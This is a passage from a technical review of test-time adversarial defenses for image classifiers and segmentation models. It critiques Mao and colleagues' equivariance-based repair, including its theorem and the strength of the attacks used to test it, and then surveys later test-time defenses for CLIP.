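Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, retested the defenses of Kang, Wu and Alfarra on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. They ran nine attacks and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all nine. The defenses changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points, which supports the 2022 findings for these three defenses. They left out Mao's defense because they chose the ones that had looked strongest in 2022, along with one that took little compute. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 attack on Mao's defense with the original CIFAR-10 batches of 512, although the code for both is public.

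## 2023 to 2026: restoring equivariance, and later test-time defenses

Mao and colleagues also replaced the contrastive loss in the 2023 paper that contained their reply. The new defense still changes the image and not the model, but the change is now meant to make the model's features equivariant. It works on one image at a time, without negative examples, so it avoids the batch problems of the 2021 defense. It also needs no separately trained network.

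### Equivariance and invariance

Suppose a model labels every pixel of a street photograph that has a car on the left. In a mirrored copy the car is on the right, and the model should label it there. Mirroring the new label map back should then give the original label map. A model F is equivariant to a transformation g if the same holds for its features:

F(x) = g⁻¹( F( g(x) ) )

where g⁻¹ undoes g. Invariance leaves out the undoing:

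F(x) = F( g(x) )

An invariant model gives a photograph and its mirror image the same features. This suits a classifier that only has to output "car", but a model that labels pixels needs features that depend on which side the car is on.

Ordinary networks are roughly equivariant on clean images, but Mao and colleagues observed that attacks often destroy this property. In one example, an attack made a model label a bicycle on the road as sidewalk. When they transformed the attacked photograph in different ways and undid each transformation on the output, the label maps differed.

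### The repair

The defender uses eight transformations: four resizings (from 0.3 to 2 times the original size), two rotations of up to 15 degrees, a horizontal flip and a color change. For each one, the defender transforms the image, computes the features, undoes the transformation on the feature map, and compares the result with the features of the untransformed image. The equivariance score is the sum of the eight cosine similarities:

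E(x) = Σ_i cos( g_i⁻¹( F( g_i(x) ) ), F(x) )

If a transformation pushes part of the image out of view, only the overlapping region counts. The defender then raises the score in 20 steps:

x′ ← project( x′ + η · sign( G + noise ) )

Here G is the normalized gradient of E at x′ and η is the step size. The noise shrinks to zero over the 20 steps and is meant to keep the search from getting stuck in a poor solution. On MS-COCO under PGD, the repaired model's mIoU was 24.5 with the noise and 16.7 without it. The projection keeps the change to each pixel within 1.25 to 2.5 times the attacker's budget, depending on the dataset.

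### The argument for many constraints

The 2021 repair used a single self-supervised task per image. A feature map of 100 × 100 positions gives 10,000 places where the features should match, and Mao and colleagues count each as a constraint. They argue that more constraints give more robustness.

Their Theorem 3.2 extends the 2021 theorem from one self-supervised label to K labels, S_1 to S_K. It assumes that each label adds information about the class Y once the attacked image X_a is known, and that it still adds some when any one other label is known too:

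I(Y; S_i | X_a) > 0 and I(Y; S_i | X_a, S_j) > 0 for i ≠ j

By the same Fano argument as in 2021, the theorem concludes that every further label strictly raises the upper bound on accuracy.

With three or more labels, this does not follow. Take four equally common classes, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and an attacked image that reveals nothing about the class. Let S_1 be the first digit, S_2 the second, and S_3 whether the two digits are equal. Any one label halves the possibilities and any second label determines the class, so both assumptions hold. But the third label adds nothing, so the bound stops rising after two. The theorem would need to assume that each label adds information beyond all the earlier ones combined. That seems unlikely for 10,000 positions in a feature map, where neighboring positions carry much of the same information. The objection to the 2021 theorem also applies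 here, because the defender computes every comparison from the attacked image with a fixed network.

Robustness rose as Mao and colleagues included more positions of the feature map, but a constraint seems to help only if the model already satisfies it on clean images, however many positions it covers. They also built an invariance version with the same eight transformations, which had to average the features over the whole map because the positions no longer lined up. On an ordinary Cityscapes model, resizing alone gave an mIoU of 26.0 with equivariance and 9.9 with invariance. But rotation by 90 degrees gave only 8.6 with equivariance, because segmentation models are not equivariant to large rotations even on clean images.

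### Results

The table gives scores without and with the repair, at a budget of 4/255. The ImageNet figures are accuracies in percent and the others are mIoU. "Ordinary" models have had no adversarial training. Without a repair, BPDA has nothing to approximate, so it gives the same score as PGD.

| Model | Clean images | PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 51.5 → 49.3 | 26.5 → 32.2 | 26.5 → 30.4 |
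| Cityscapes, adversarially trained | 53.23 → 48.74 | 26.61 → 29.65 | 26.61 → 29.83 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary | 58.29 → 37.95 | 1.31 → 30.76 | 1.31 → 11.64 |
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary | 69.52 → 56.58 | 6.46 → 43.51 | 6.46 → 25.68 |
| MS-COCO, ordinary | 63.02 → 44.71 | 2.62 → 24.51 | 2.62 → 18.69 |

On ImageNet, the repair raises accuracy by 3.9 points under BPDA, 2.4 points more than random noise does. That difference is small, about 24 images if the sample was 1,000, but it is three times the contrastive loss's margin over noise in the same test. The repair improves overall accuracy only when more than about 36% of incoming images are adversarial.

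The adversarially trained Cityscapes model gives the best evidence for the defense. BPDA reduced the invariance version's score from 27.74 to 23.31, below the undefended model, so the attack could do damage. But the equivariance version scored slightly higher under BPDA than under PGD, as the contrastive repair had, so the attack could probably have been stronger.

Houdini, an attack whose loss is designed to lower mIoU directly, was also a stronger starting point for an adaptive attack than PGD. It reduced the undefended model's mIoU to 23.47, about three points lower than PGD did. A tester could combine Houdini's loss with BPDA, but Mao and colleagues report no such attack.

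A defender can give up some robustness to protect clean performance. On this model, limiting the repair to 4/255 instead of 10/255 reduces the gain under BPDA from 3.2 points to 1.9 and the drop in the clean score from 4.5 to 0.9.

For ordinary models, the gains under PGD are much larger, but BPDA removes about two thirds of the gain on Cityscapes. Without any repair, the adversarially trained version of the same network scores 26.61 under attack and 53.23 on clean images, both higher than the repaired ordinary network's 11.64 and 37.95.

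Mao and colleagues repeated the combined-loss attack from 2021 with the equivariance score in place of the contrastive loss, and it again made almost no difference (30.28 instead of 30.76 on the ordinary Cityscapes model). Their BPDA attack on the ordinary models had only ten steps, whereas Croce and colleagues had used 1,000 against the defense by Shi and colleagues. They also don't mention EoT, although the repair adds noise at every step. The scores under BPDA are therefore upper bounds that a longer attack might lower considerably. No independent group appears to have published an adaptive test of this defense.

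### Running time and detection

On MS-COCO, the repair increased the time per image from 0.016 to 1.653 seconds, a factor of about 100, and memory use from 0.4 to 10.4 gigabytes. This also slows thorough testing, since a 1,000-step attack on a single image would take nearly half an hour at that speed, and averaging 16 runs at each step would take more than seven hours.

To save time, Mao and colleagues suggest computing the equivariance score first and repairing only images with a low score. Detection takes 0.169 seconds, about a tenth of the time for a repair. It also limits the harm that repair does to clean images. The ordinary Cityscapes model had a clean score of 51.13 with detection, compared with 37.95 when the defender repaired every image. Mao and colleagues state that detection reduces robustness only slightly, but they give no figures for attacked images. An attacker who kept an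 image's score just above the threshold would avoid the repair, and they report no test of this.

### Do attacks break equivariance?

The defense assumes that an attack lowers the equivariance score and that the repair brings it back. Mao and colleagues measured the average score at each stage:

| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Cityscapes | 0.694 | 0.448 | 0.713 |
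| PASCAL VOC | 0.900 | 0.642 | 0.921 |
| MS-COCO | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.914 |

The three segmentation datasets fit the assumption, but ImageNet does not. The attack left the average equivariance score on ImageNet almost unchanged, yet the repair raised accuracy under PGD by 5.7 points. Restoring lost equivariance can hardly explain this gain if almost none was lost. The score would also give a detector little basis for telling attacked images from clean ones.

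Mao and colleagues do not say which models and attacks produced these scores. The only ImageNet model in the paper is adversarially trained, and such a model's features probably change less under attack. The repair also raises the score above its clean value on all four datasets, making the images more equivariant than natural ones. This may help in the same way as averaging a model's answers over several views of an image, whether or not the attack reduced equivariance.

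### The claim about natural structure

In his October 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Robust Machine Learning by Integrating Context*, Mao applied his talk's claim about "intrinsic structure" to machine learning in general, not only vision. He called the worst-case robustness an analytical result with strong empirical gains.

The analytical part rests on the 2021 and 2023 theorems, which have the gaps described above and concern an upper bound on accuracy, whereas a worst-case claim would need a guaranteed minimum. The claim has better support when there is no attacker. In the 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues used a closely related measure of equivariance to detect 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur and fog. On Cityscapes, for 14 of the 15 kinds, a damaged image scored as less equivariant than an undamaged one at least 94% of the time.

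A designer can also build equivariance into the network. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) proposes such architectures, on the theory that their features will react less to perturbations that don't match any of the built-in transformations. The experiments test them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against PGD and a one-step attack. These networks are static at test time, so testers can run AutoAttack on them directly. However, Mao and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Kamath and colleagues that training a network to be more equivariant made it less robust to adversarial perturbations, and they present repair at test time as a way around this.

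Exact symmetry protects against attacks that use the same symmetry. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) tests image classifiers against adversarial cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge of the image return at the opposite edge. Strictly invariant networks were much more robust than a version that also received information about position. The networks performed more alike under ordinary shifts, to which the design is not exactly invariant. This protection does not automatically extend to the pixel changes that Mao's defenses are meant to repair.

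### Test-time repairs for CLIP

Much of the recent work on repairing images concerns CLIP, a model that links images and text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle categories it wasn't trained to label. Adversarial training considerably lowers CLIP's accuracy on clean images, which makes it attractive to repair images at prediction time instead.

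Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed a repair called test-time counterattack (TTC). They had noticed that a little random noise moves the features of an attacked image less than those of a clean one. TTC adds this noise, and if the features barely move, it changes the image in a few steps to push its features as far as possible from where they began. Unlike Mao's repairs, TTC has no target that represents a natural image.

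Across 16 datasets, TTC raised average accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. The attacker had full knowledge of CLIP but was unaware of TTC. Xing and colleagues gave a formula for an attack that takes TTC into account and conceded that it might break the defense, but reported no results for it.

Later tests with stronger standard attacks defeated TTC. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, a 2026 paper, reports an average accuracy of 4.3% for TTC on eight datasets under 100-step PGD at 4/255. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, divided 16 datasets into four groups and found at most 0.6% accuracy in any group under AutoAttack's version of PGD at the same budget. TTC fails partly because its noise test relies on a fixed threshold for feature movement. That movement rises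 and falls irregularly as the attack gets stronger, so the threshold cannot reliably separate attacked images from clean ones.

Nie and colleagues' defense blurs the image and treats it as attacked if blurring changes its features a lot. It then adjusts the image to move its features toward those of the blurred copy and away from those of the image it received. Average accuracy was 58.1% under PGD at 1/255, close to the 62.9% on clean images.

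These results probably come from transfer attacks computed on the original CLIP. For comparison, Nie and colleagues also tested TeCoA, a version of CLIP that Mao and other colleagues had adversarially trained, and the attack lowered its accuracy only from 43.6% to 42.3%. Xing and colleagues gave the attacker full access to each model and measured a drop from 40.3% to 26.5% for their own version of TeCoA at the same budget.

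Another sign is that the defense sometimes did better on attacked images than on clean ones. On a dataset of aircraft types, it classified 31.2% of attacked images correctly but only 22.7% of clean ones, so an attacker who knew about the defense would do better to submit the clean image. This is probably because the attacker used the correct label to compute the perturbation. The perturbation then contains information about that label, which a repair that reverses the perturbation can recover. Nie and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and another of their tests fits it. On ImageNet at 4/255, the defense kept 60.3% accuracy against a PGD attack that used the correct label, but 49.7% against one that used no label. This effect may also account for some of the gains of Mao's defenses under ordinary PGD.

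The defense in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* repairs several randomly altered copies of an image and averages CLIP's scores for them. It reached 61.4% accuracy against ordinary PGD, in the test where TTC got 4.3%. Leaving out small rotations, shifts and changes of scale reduced accuracy from 45.2% to 6.0% in a test on a smaller CLIP model. The paper also describes an adaptive attack, which was not used for the 61.4% result. This attack runs the whole defense at every step and combines BPDA with EoT, as Croce and colleagues had recommended.
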